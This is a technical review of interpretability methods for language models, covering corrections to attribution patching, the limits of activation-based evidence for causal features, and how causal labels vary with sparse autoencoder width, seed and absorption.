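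Half of this is 0.48, and adding it to the AtP score of −2.56 gives −2.08, the exact effect of removing the feature. For v₁ = (1, 0) the term is zero, so the AtP score was already exact. The correction is exact here because the metric has no terms above the second order. In a real model, the higher-order error Φ remains.

A transformer's full Hessian H would be enormous, but the calculation requires only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which software can compute without storing H. The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates that number with a second backward pass. The dot product of this result with δ is δᵀHδ.

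On the feature test in GPT-2 small, the correction reduced the average error by 81.5% at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9. Its effect on labels is easier to see for attention heads, where the original errors are larger. Zhang and Wang describe head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), which belongs to the known name-completion circuit. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. AtP estimated the effect at 0.174, ranking the head 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A circuit of the top 20 heads would therefore leave this head out under AtP and include it after the correction, though the corrected score was still only about half the exact effect.

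When the change is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal parts and applies the formula to each part, computing a new gradient and Hessian-vector product each time. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

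| Task and model | AtP | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Facts, Gemma 2 2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

On Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error, while using five steps reduced it below AtP's. With equal compute, the multi-step method and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step method did better on the other two.

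Zhang and Wang do not discuss why integrated gradients remains inaccurate in the last two rows. Their version moves one head at a time, so with enough points the result should converge to that head's exact effect. Yet on the factual task, two different ways of following the same path both leave an error of about 41%. On Pythia-410M, going from 10 points to 35 did not reduce the error (17.3% against 18.5%), so too few points can't be the main reason for the error there. A more likely explanation is some mismatch between the estimated intervention and the one used to produce the reference values. If so, the mismatch also accounts for part of AtP's error in those rows.

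### What the correction costs

The value of these corrections depends on how many features can share a computation. Correcting a single feature takes one forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching it directly takes only one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

Zhang and colleagues' timings support this. On name completion in Gemma 2 9B, exact patching of all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 125 seconds. A second-order correction for 256 of them took 19 seconds, about eight times as long per neuron. Integrated gradients with eight points took 147 seconds for the same 256, longer than patching the entire layer. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible on Llama 3.1 8B because ten points for each of its 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching of those heads takes 1,024 forward passes, which they needed anyway to obtain the reference values.

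A single Hessian-vector product can score all features if δ contains the changes to all of them at once, but the scores then divide the joint effect between the features instead of estimating the effect of changing each one alone. In the two-feature example, the scores are −0.8 and −1.28, the same as those from integrated gradients with shared runs. Zhang and Wang define their correction for one component at a time, but elsewhere they describe an implementation that uses two backward passes per prompt for all components, which would be the shared version. The difference between the two versions is small when features hardly interact and matters most for the redundant features that single-feature scores already handle badly.

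### Predicting which scores are wrong

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term as a warning sign. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |AtP|)

When R is near zero, curvature hardly matters, and when R is near 1, curvature could cancel or double the estimate. R is 0.48/2.56, or about 0.19, for f₂ in the two-feature example, and 1.32 for head L4H11.

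On a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, flagging everything with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. This flagged 40% of the sample, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. These figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were off by more than half, so a flagged estimate is roughly twice as likely to be bad as one picked at random. Flagging worked much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

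One proposal is to screen all components with AtP, flag those with a high R, and correct only the flagged ones. This reportedly gets 97% of the benefit of a full correction with 28% of the computation. But computing R requires δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of that value, so once R has been computed for a component, correcting its AtP estimate takes only one addition. R is therefore more useful for deciding which components to test with exact patching or the multi-step method.

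### Learning from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses exact patching to correct the scores. It relies on the errors within a prompt often having the same sign. It patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to the score of every component it hasn't patched. In their main experiments, it made 256 exact measurements per layer. It used 64 of them on a pilot sample drawn equally from eight bands of scores, and the remaining 192 on the components with the largest scores.

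On the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP's average error was 17–26% lower than the error from spending the same computing time only on checking the largest scores. The absolute gains are modest. In one comparison on name completion, total error was 1.47% of the total effect for AtP, 1.29% after checking the largest scores, and 0.95% with Guided-AP.

The benefit is even smaller for causal labels, because adding one number to every unchecked score leaves those scores in the same order, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Zhang and colleagues have not tried the method on sparse autoencoder features. The correction would also have to be limited to active features, since applying it to inactive ones would give them a false score.

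In one control experiment, they calculated the shared correction from the components with the largest scores instead of from a representative sample. This made the overall error larger than with no shared correction in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it in two of the three Gemma settings. The result is useful even to researchers who don't adopt the method, because it shows that AtP's accuracy on the top candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on everything else.

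Labels are usually based on averages over prompts, which can still be biased. In two Qwen models with seven and eight billion parameters, most of the errors in the average effects of attention heads had the same sign, so a larger dataset would not remove them. Guided-AP can estimate this bias from 50 calibration prompts and subtract it. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on name completion in one of the models and had no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. Where the calibration helped, it took long enough that it was worthwhile only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

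### Screening with AtP and checking exactly

Given these compute requirements, the sensible default is to rank all features with AtP and then patch the top candidates exactly. The exact check should use the same metric, prompts and replacement value as the label, keep the SAE error fixed, and run in at least 32-bit precision if the effects are small.

The number of candidates to check depends on what the result is for. To get an average error of 1% of the total effect over all the neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, checking from the largest score downwards, Zhang and colleagues needed 32 exact measurements for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for name completion and 5,664 for factual completion. Labelling candidates as above or below the threshold takes far fewer measurements, because small errors in scores far below the threshold don't change the labels.

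Exact checks on the top candidates remove false positives but miss features that AtP ranked too low. Checking more candidates helps; for example, someone looking for the 20 most important heads in GPT-2 small would find L4H11 by checking the top 30. It also helps to reserve some checks for early-layer features, because a single ranking over the whole model may place them too low.

Researchers can estimate how many causal features were missed by patching a random sample of the rejected ones, but the sample has to be large. If none of 300 rejected features passes the threshold, the share that would pass could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 328 labelled causal, up to about 160 features could have been missed. Sampling more heavily from features that scored just below the cutoff gives a better chance of finding them.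 Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of unchecked components together, which covers many more of them per run. If many groups have little effect, a large individual effect is unlikely, unless other components in its group keep cancelling it.

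## Can a feature's activations show whether it is causal?

A feature's activations generally can't show whether it is causal, but they can narrow the search. Many studies pick features from activation data and then intervene on them. For example, one selection method in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) keeps the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a measure of the model's correctness. Other studies compare a feature's average activation on two classes of prompts, or train a linear probe and look at its weights. These methods measure how a feature varies with the behaviour across ordinary prompts, but a causal label depends on what happens when someone changes the feature and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

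### Why the effect can remain undetermined

Suppose an activation vector has two coordinates that happen to be equal on every prompt, so it is always (X, X) for some varying number X. Someone who records the activations and the output finds that the output always equals X. Two different functions fit these records:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ and G(x₁, x₂) = x₁

F and G agree on every activation that the prompts produce. Raising x₁ by 1 while holding x₂ fixed leaves the output unchanged under F but raises it by 1 under G. The function x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) also fits the recorded data for any number t, and the same edit changes its output by t. The effect could therefore have any size and either sign, even though the correlation between x₁ and the output on these prompts is exactly 1 in every case.

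Guo and colleagues give a general proof that observed activations cannot determine the effect of an edit if the average edit lies partly outside the span of the differences between the observed activation vectors. In that case, one can add a linear term to the model's response that is zero on all the observed activations and has any chosen slope along the edit. Adding this term changes the edit's effect by an arbitrary amount but leaves every correlation, class mean, rank test and probe coefficient the same.

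How much this matters in practice depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the differences they observed spanned at most ten dimensions of a space with hundreds or thousands. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, so the 99.9% figure depends on their experimental design.

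The proof also assumes that the researcher knows only the function's values on the prompts. A researcher who has the model's weights can compute the gradient at an observed activation, which gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which the prompts never vary.

### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation has no units of effect, so it can't be compared directly with an attribution patching score. Guo and colleagues therefore use a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the output against the component of the activation vector along the feature's direction. The slope of that line is the probe coefficient. Multiplying it by the average change that an intervention makes to this component gives a predicted effect, ρ. They prove that ρ differs from the average first-order effect α by exactly three terms:

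ρ − α = s + c − e

Each term is the whole of the gap in one of their small examples.

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s | The slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | x is −1 or 1, F = x³, add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable, c | Something else varies with the feature, and the edit leaves it unchanged | H = (X, X), F = x₂, add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
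| Edit–gradient covariance, e | The edit is larger on prompts where the slope is steeper (or shallower) | x is 0 or 2, F = x²/4, set x to 0 | −½ | −1 |

In the x³ example, the outputs are −1 and 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1, but the derivative 3x² is 3 at both points. The (X, X) example is the one above, with F as the true function. A probe on x₁ fits perfectly and predicts an effect of 1, but the model doesn't use x₁. This is likely to happen with dictionaries, because a concept may be spread over several features that fire together, and the later layers may use only some of them.

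The covariance term is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but it can be large for ablation. In the x²/4 example, zero ablation changes only the prompts where x is 2. The edit on those prompts is −2 and the slope is 1, so their product is −2, which averages to −1 over both kinds of prompt. The probe instead multiplies the average edit of −1 by the average slope of ½ and gets −½. The covariance term is the difference, −½.

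The gap is the difference between the probe's prediction and the first-order estimate, so it can come from an error in either one. In the last example, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the exact average effect is −½, as the probe predicts. The first-order estimate is twice that size.

### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in the same four GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models as in their steering and ablation tests, with one dictionary per model. Their eleven tasks include naming capitals, giving a word's last letter, completing names and adding numbers. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe trained on all the prompts together mostly learns to tell answers apart. They excluded the antonym task from the main analysis because it had too few comparable prompts. They chose the features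 with FDFI, a method that uses only activations and outputs.

The first-order effect of steering a feature by one unit was typically 3–5% of the probe coefficient. It was below 10% of the coefficient for at least three quarters of the 756 feature–task pairs, to within a percentage point in one model.

Noise explains part of this gap, because the groups of prompts are small and noise inflates the typical size of a coefficient. When Guo and colleagues simulated what would happen if every true coefficient equalled the first-order effect, the median ratio was still only 7–23%. But none of the 20,000 simulations per model gave a ratio as low as the real one, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. Noise may well explain the disagreements in sign, since the coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs for 22–36% of pairs, which is less than noise alone would produce. There is firmer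 evidence of real disagreement in the 141 pairs where both quantities were clearly different from zero, 27 of which had opposite signs.

In the single-feature ablations, the gradient had the right sign 91–97% of the time, while the probe had it only 17–35% of the time. Random guessing would get about half right, but the probe's figure needs careful interpretation because Guo and colleagues left out ablations with no effect and counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts zero for any feature inactive there, even if the feature was active earlier in the prompt.

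Their breakdown by feature allows a fairer comparison. Of the 548 pairs with a non-negligible first-order effect, 213 involved a feature that never fired at the final token. The probe made a non-negligible prediction for 331 of the others, and the prediction's sign matched that of the first-order effect in 217 of those (about two thirds). The probe is therefore somewhat informative where it makes a prediction, but it overstates the size of the effect, typically by a factor of 7 to 11 even when the sign is right.

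Probes were still inaccurate when they used activations averaged over every position in the prompt. They almost never predicted an effect of zero, but they overstated the effect and got its sign wrong for 16–54% of pairs, depending on the model and the kind of average.

### Does a gradient choose better features?

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested whether activations show which features are causal. They used questions about short passages, and only those that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly. For each question, they ranked features by activation times gradient, which is the negative of the attribution score for zero ablation, and kept those that supported the answer. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activation alone. They then set the top features in each ranking to zero and counted how many answers remained exactly right.

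| Features removed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1, layer 9 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10, layer 9 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 50, layer 9 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Same rule, layer 20 | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Same rule, layer 31 | 69.5% | 6.5% |

At layer 9, the set of about 50 features ranked highest by activation and the set ranked highest by gradient had only 18% of their members in common. Across different questions about the same passage, the activation set stayed nearly the same (90% overlap), while the gradient set changed much more (50% overlap). Activation mostly reflects the passage, and the gradient also reflects what the question requires.

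Disrupting a model's answer is easier than making it give a particular one. When Shu and colleagues swapped in the top features from another question about the same passage, the model gave that question's answer at most 8% of the time, and at most 4.6% when they chose the features by activation.

Guo and colleagues compared selection rules on held-out prompts by removing up to ten features per task. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the answer's log probability more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task, and more than sets chosen by differences in class means in 24 of them. The test is biased towards the first-order sets, because they were chosen to maximise the quantity it measures. Even so, the comparison with FDFI was inconclusive. The first-order sets did better in 23 combinations, but FDFI's sets had the larger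 average effect on the smaller Gemma model, and the first-order sets' overall advantage could have come from the choice of tasks. Some activation-based methods are evidently much better than others at finding features whose removal changes the answer's log probability.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied which features a probe depends on when it detects whether a statement is true. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then by the average absolute slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one.

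Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller on held-out statements, 12.2% versus 8.5%.

Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also tried selecting features by a combination of alignment and activation. Ablating the top 16 features from this selection flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned features. It also flipped more than the 13% for the 16 features on both lists, even though this selection uses no gradient from the model. Much of the apparent failure of observational evidence here comes from not multiplying alignment by activation.

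### Features that detect and features that promote

A feature can respond reliably to a word without causing the model to output it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure these two roles separately. They first pass a feature's decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and list the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The **input score** is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list.

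For the **output score**, they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the listed token that then ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, its value is

(1 − r/V) p

and the output score is the increase in this value over the unsteered run.

One study measured an input score and an output score for 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Most features did not score high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Both scores were low in between. One layer-8 feature fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score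 of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to filter features on AxBench, a steering benchmark. They report improvements of two to three times over the benchmark's published results for sparse autoencoders. The gains over their own unfiltered runs were smaller, with the combined score rising from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting alone scored about 1.07.

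The output score only measures which tokens a feature's direction promotes directly, so a feature with a low score can still have a causal role. For example, a feature that detects the plural noun in "The teachers" may never promote a plural noun, but later layers can use it to choose "are". Attribution patching with the agreement metric would detect this effect. The output score is better for choosing features for steering than for deciding which features belong in a circuit.

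Steering and ablation can also favour different features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. This is compatible with the weak ablation results for probe-aligned features, because steering adds a direction whether or not the feature is active.

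### Firing rate and geometry

How often a feature fires did not consistently predict whether it was causal in Sarkar and Deka's test of 20 dictionaries of four types. The rank correlation between firing rate and causal membership was negative in standard ReLU dictionaries and two variants of them (gated and p-anneal), ranging from −0.70 to −0.10. Rarely active features were somewhat more likely to be causal in these dictionaries, though at −0.10 the relationship is very weak. In TopK dictionaries the correlation was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the TopK rule, which they argue ties how often a feature is active to how strongly it is active, and activation strength enters the score directly. Across all 20 dictionaries the correlation was 0.24, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the criterion for success. A filter that discards rare features before scoring could therefore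 remove causal ones in some dictionaries and be harmless in others.

The geometry of the dictionary was no more helpful for identifying causal features. Their decoder directions had about the same length and average similarity to the rest of the dictionary as those of matched controls. The controls were matched for magnitude. If that means the length of the decoder direction, the agreement on length was guaranteed. Both measures are coarse, and neither captures how a direction relates to the output.

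Ease of interpretation didn't distinguish causal features from controls either. A small language model rated the coherence of the 20 highest-scoring features and 20 controls on a five-point scale, and it rated the causal features 0.15 points lower. With only 40 features and one automated rater, this is weak evidence of any difference.

### What activation data is good for

Activations are most reliable for ruling features out. Zero-ablating a feature that is never active changes nothing, so activation records can eliminate most of a dictionary without any gradients. FDFI's results suggest that a good activation-based ranking of the remaining features can supply candidates for attribution patching and exact checks.

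Activations are the right evidence for some claims that aren't causal. Researchers can test a description of what a feature responds to on new examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature. A monitor that detects deception or errors needs features that predict them, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model uses. They also note that researchers can use a dictionary for exploration before choosing what to predict, when there may be no metric to differentiate.

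Statistics that take little compute to collect can even help predict the consequences of an intervention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) forecast how consistent a feature's steering effect would be across contexts and how much it would disturb other features. Its predictors, which included decoder geometry, patterns of joint activation and the feature's direct effect on the logits, did better than firing frequency or activation strength alone. This is compatible with the result of Guo and colleagues, because a direct effect on the logits comes from the model's weights, which their theorem doesn't count as observational evidence, and because a forecast can be right on average without being guaranteed for any one feature. The consistency of steering effects also varies between features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*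 (2026) cites evidence that these effects change with the input and the wording of the prompt, and sometimes go against the intended direction.

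## How far do the labels depend on the dictionary?

The choice of dictionary affects how a layer's effect on the output is divided among features, but not the size of that effect. With a contrasting prompt, the scores of all the features and the SAE error at one token add up to the score for replacing the whole activation vector, which is the same for every dictionary. A causal label depends on one feature's share of that total, so the features labeled causal can differ between dictionaries.

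### Splitting

A feature in a narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific features in a wider one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary, which has one feature for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for those that start with uppercase "L", rather than a single feature for both.

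Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for both lowercase and uppercase text, and removing it lowers the metric by 0.12 on every prompt. If the threshold for the average effect is 0.1, the feature counts as causal. In a wider dictionary, a lowercase feature is active on half of the prompts and an uppercase feature on the other half. Each has an effect of 0.12 where it is active and none elsewhere, so each averages 0.06 and neither counts as causal, although removing both still lowers the metric by 0.12 on every prompt. If the effect were 0.3 instead of 0.12, each would average 0.15, and the wider dictionary would have two causal features where the narrow one has one.

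| Average effect of the single feature | Average effect of each half | Causal features before the split | Causal features after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | 2 |

A wider dictionary can thus lower or raise the number of causal features while the model stays the same. Unlike in overdetermination, the features' individual effects here add up to their joint effect, so someone who knew which features belonged together could recover the 0.12 by adding their scores.

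### Absorption

Absorption is a kind of splitting that is harder to notice. It happens when one property implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0) for an ordinary word that starts with S and (1, 1) for "short", where the second coordinate stands for the word itself. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active features for "short", with activations that sum to 2. If the second feature instead points along (1, 1)/√2, it can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are exact, but the second uses fewer active features and has a smaller L1 penalty, so training favours it. The feature for starting with S then stays inactive on "short".

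The causal effect also depends on the dictionary. If the metric rises by 0.3 per unit of the first coordinate and does not depend on the second, removing the S feature from "short" has an effect of −0.3 in the first dictionary and 0 in the second, where the feature for "short" has the −0.3 effect instead. If the prompts used 20 different words and each word had its own absorbing feature, each of those features would have an average effect of −0.015. None would pass a threshold of 0.1, although the first letter contributes 0.3 to the metric on every prompt.

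Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the first letter of various words and measured the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the others. One feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which the model could still spell. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature. Its direction had about a fifth of the S feature's similarity to a probe for the letter, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed the probe's direction from this feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

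They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is inactive and one other feature dominates. ReLU dictionaries, the kind used in the agreement study, may be among the worst affected. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* originally found little absorption in them, but after improving their training, it found more than in any other type. The original low figure probably came from features that never fired.

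An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a property is missing, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. If the S feature scores zero on "short", the model may still have used the first letter.

### Different seeds, different features

Dictionaries with the same width, sparsity and training data can also differ. Training starts from random weights and the loss function has many local minima, so the random seed affects which features a dictionary learns.

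Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many features two TopK dictionaries share when trained on the same data in the same order. They matched features across the two dictionaries to maximize average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 features were shared for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

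Agreement is much higher in small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features across five seeds, with only 15 features per dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), matches fell from 91.8% at a width of 512 to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. (The widest dictionary also had twice as many active features per token, which Paulo and Belrose found reduces agreement as well.)

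A high match rate doesn't guarantee equal labels either. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. If the gradient points along the first, the slope along the second is 70% as large, so at the same activation a score of 0.12 becomes 0.084 and falls below the threshold. If the gradient points in another direction, the difference can be larger.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers can do much better than 30%. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models. But this is the average similarity of the matched pairs, which isn't comparable with a share of features. If 60 of 100 pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though only 60 features were shared.

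Their experiments with synthetic data are more informative about the cause. When a dictionary had 160 features for 80 true directions, its features matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but the features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more features than true directions, each run can learn a different set of features that match the directions well. Two researchers could therefore publish different but accurate lists of causal features.

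### Do the unstable features matter?

Seed dependence would be less of a problem if it mainly affected features that hardly influence the output, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Training on ten times as much data still left about 8% unstable.

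They then removed random groups of each kind and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Stable features fire about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened predictions far more. Because the test removes whole groups, it would also have detected an effect that many unstable features share. But it measured average loss on general text, which a feature that matters only for verb agreement could barely affect.

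The unstable features occupied nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not random noise, but their directions within it differed between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data by placing 20 of 100 true directions in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

The choice of directions can change the labels. Suppose an activation in the plane is (2, 0) and the gradient is (0.06, 0). One run learns a feature along the first axis, which gets a score of −0.12 for zero ablation. Another run learns two features at 45 degrees on either side of that axis, each with an activation of √2 and a slope of 0.06/√2, so each gets a score of −0.06. At a threshold of 0.1, only the first run's feature is labeled causal.

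The type of dictionary also matters. In the same GPT-2 layer, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU dictionary with a similar L0, but that dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. The agreement study's ReLU dictionaries should therefore be less seed-dependent than most, even if absorption affects them more. Stability across seeds has to be checked directly, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in short training runs, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

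### How the number of causal features grows with width

Sarkar and Deka tested how a dictionary's width affects the number of causal features. They used *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at seven widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576, and chose versions with about the same L0. They set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the narrowest dictionary passed, then used the same threshold for the wider ones.

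| Width | Causal features | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | 2.00% |
| 32,768 | 240 | 0.73% |
| 65,536 | 171 | 0.26% |
| 131,072 | 532 | 0.41% |
| 262,144 | 488 | 0.19% |
| 524,288 | 763 | 0.15% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.14% |

Over this 64-fold increase in width, the number of features that fire more than once in 10,000 tokens grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of causal features grew only 4.35-fold. Sarkar and Deka conclude that wider dictionaries mostly add features that represent something about the text without influencing the output.

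They attribute the dip at 65,536 to splitting, as in the first row of the earlier table. This is plausible but untested, because they hadn't saved the decoder directions needed to check which features had split. The dip also makes the growth figure depend on the starting width. The count grows 8.3-fold from 65,536 upwards, while the width grows 16-fold.

The reported 95% confidence interval for the 4.35-fold growth is 3.86 to 4.91. It comes from resampling the features within each dictionary, so it doesn't include variation from retraining the dictionaries. The *Gemma Scope* team told Paulo and Belrose that all its dictionaries started from the same seed, so comparing more of them wouldn't measure that variation either. The count tripled between two neighbouring widths, which suggests that individual dictionaries could vary much more than the interval indicates.

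**The choice of L0.** When Sarkar and Deka used the standard versions of the dictionaries, whose L0 varies with width, the count rose 88-fold to 28,801, outpacing the growth in width. They treat this as an artefact of the changing L0 and the matched series as the real measurement. Matching L0 makes the dictionaries more comparable, but it also causes some of the slow growth in the count. With a fixed number of active features per token, the average feature in the widest dictionary fires one sixty-fourth as often as in the narrowest. A score that averages over passages falls with the firing rate unless the feature's effect grows to compensate. The count could therefore level off because features fire less often, even if each one still matters when it is active.

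**The choice of threshold.** The difference between causal and firing features also disappears at a low enough threshold.

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth in causal features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 12.3-fold |
| 1 | 4.35-fold |
| 3 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 4.4-fold |

At a tenth of the original threshold, the number of causal features grows faster than the number of firing features. Sarkar and Deka had decided in advance that the test would pass if growth stayed below 10-fold at four or more of these five thresholds. It stayed below 10-fold at three, so they report the test as failed. They argue that noise passes the two lowest thresholds, which may be true, but small effects from split features would produce the same pattern.

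The paper's appendix reports a different sweep, in which growth stays between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold. According to the text, the thresholds ranged from a quarter to four times the original, which would conflict with the 12.3-fold growth at 0.3. But the thresholds in a caption are up to 64 times stricter, in which case the sweep did not include the low thresholds where the first sweep failed.

There is better support in a measure that needs no threshold, the participation ratio:

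(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is a feature's average absolute score. If N features shared the attribution equally, the ratio would be N. Sarkar and Deka found that it stays near 280 at all widths. If every feature had split into two equal halves, it would have doubled, so the features with the largest scores can't all be splitting evenly as the dictionary grows.

### Is there a ceiling?

To estimate where the count would level off, Sarkar and Deka fit the curve

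N(m) = κ(1 − e^(−m/τ))

to the four widest dictionaries, where m is the width. The estimated ceiling κ is 1,990. They interpret it as approximately the number of dimensions in which the layer's activations affect the output, which can't exceed the 2,304 dimensions of the residual stream.

The data barely constrain κ. One method gives a 95% interval from 0 to 4,225 and another from 545 to 5,130. Both intervals include values below the 1,427 features already counted. The curve also fits poorly at a width of 131,072, where it predicts 275 causal features instead of 532. Sarkar and Deka consider the ratio of κ to the number of dimensions more robust, since two kinds of curve give 0.86 and 0.77. But dividing κ by a constant 2,304 dimensions leaves its relative uncertainty unchanged, and the second method's interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.2.

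Sarkar and Deka explain the count of 28,801 by correctly noting that many features can lie along the same causal direction, so a count of features isn't a count of dimensions. But this also applies to the matched series, so a ceiling slightly below 2,304 is no evidence that the count measures dimensions.

### Random encoders and decoders

Sarkar and Deka also replaced parts of the narrowest dictionary and counted again at the same threshold.

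| Encoder | Decoder | Causal features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 328 |
| Trained | Random directions | 225 |
| Trained | Trained directions, shuffled between features | 170 |
| Random | Trained | 3,040 |

They conclude from the last row that the trained encoder mainly suppresses features. The random encoder activated nearly all 16,384 features, so the result also repeats the effect of a higher L0. A random encoder limited to the original number of active features per token would show whether it matters which features the trained encoder selects.

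The second row matters more for causal labels, because a dictionary with random directions still had 69% as many causal features as the trained one. Almost any direction has some component along the gradient, so a feature with a high enough activation can pass the threshold without pointing at anything the model represents. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a feature's direction has a special role in the model. The trained directions do contribute, since assigning them to the wrong features cut the count by almost half.

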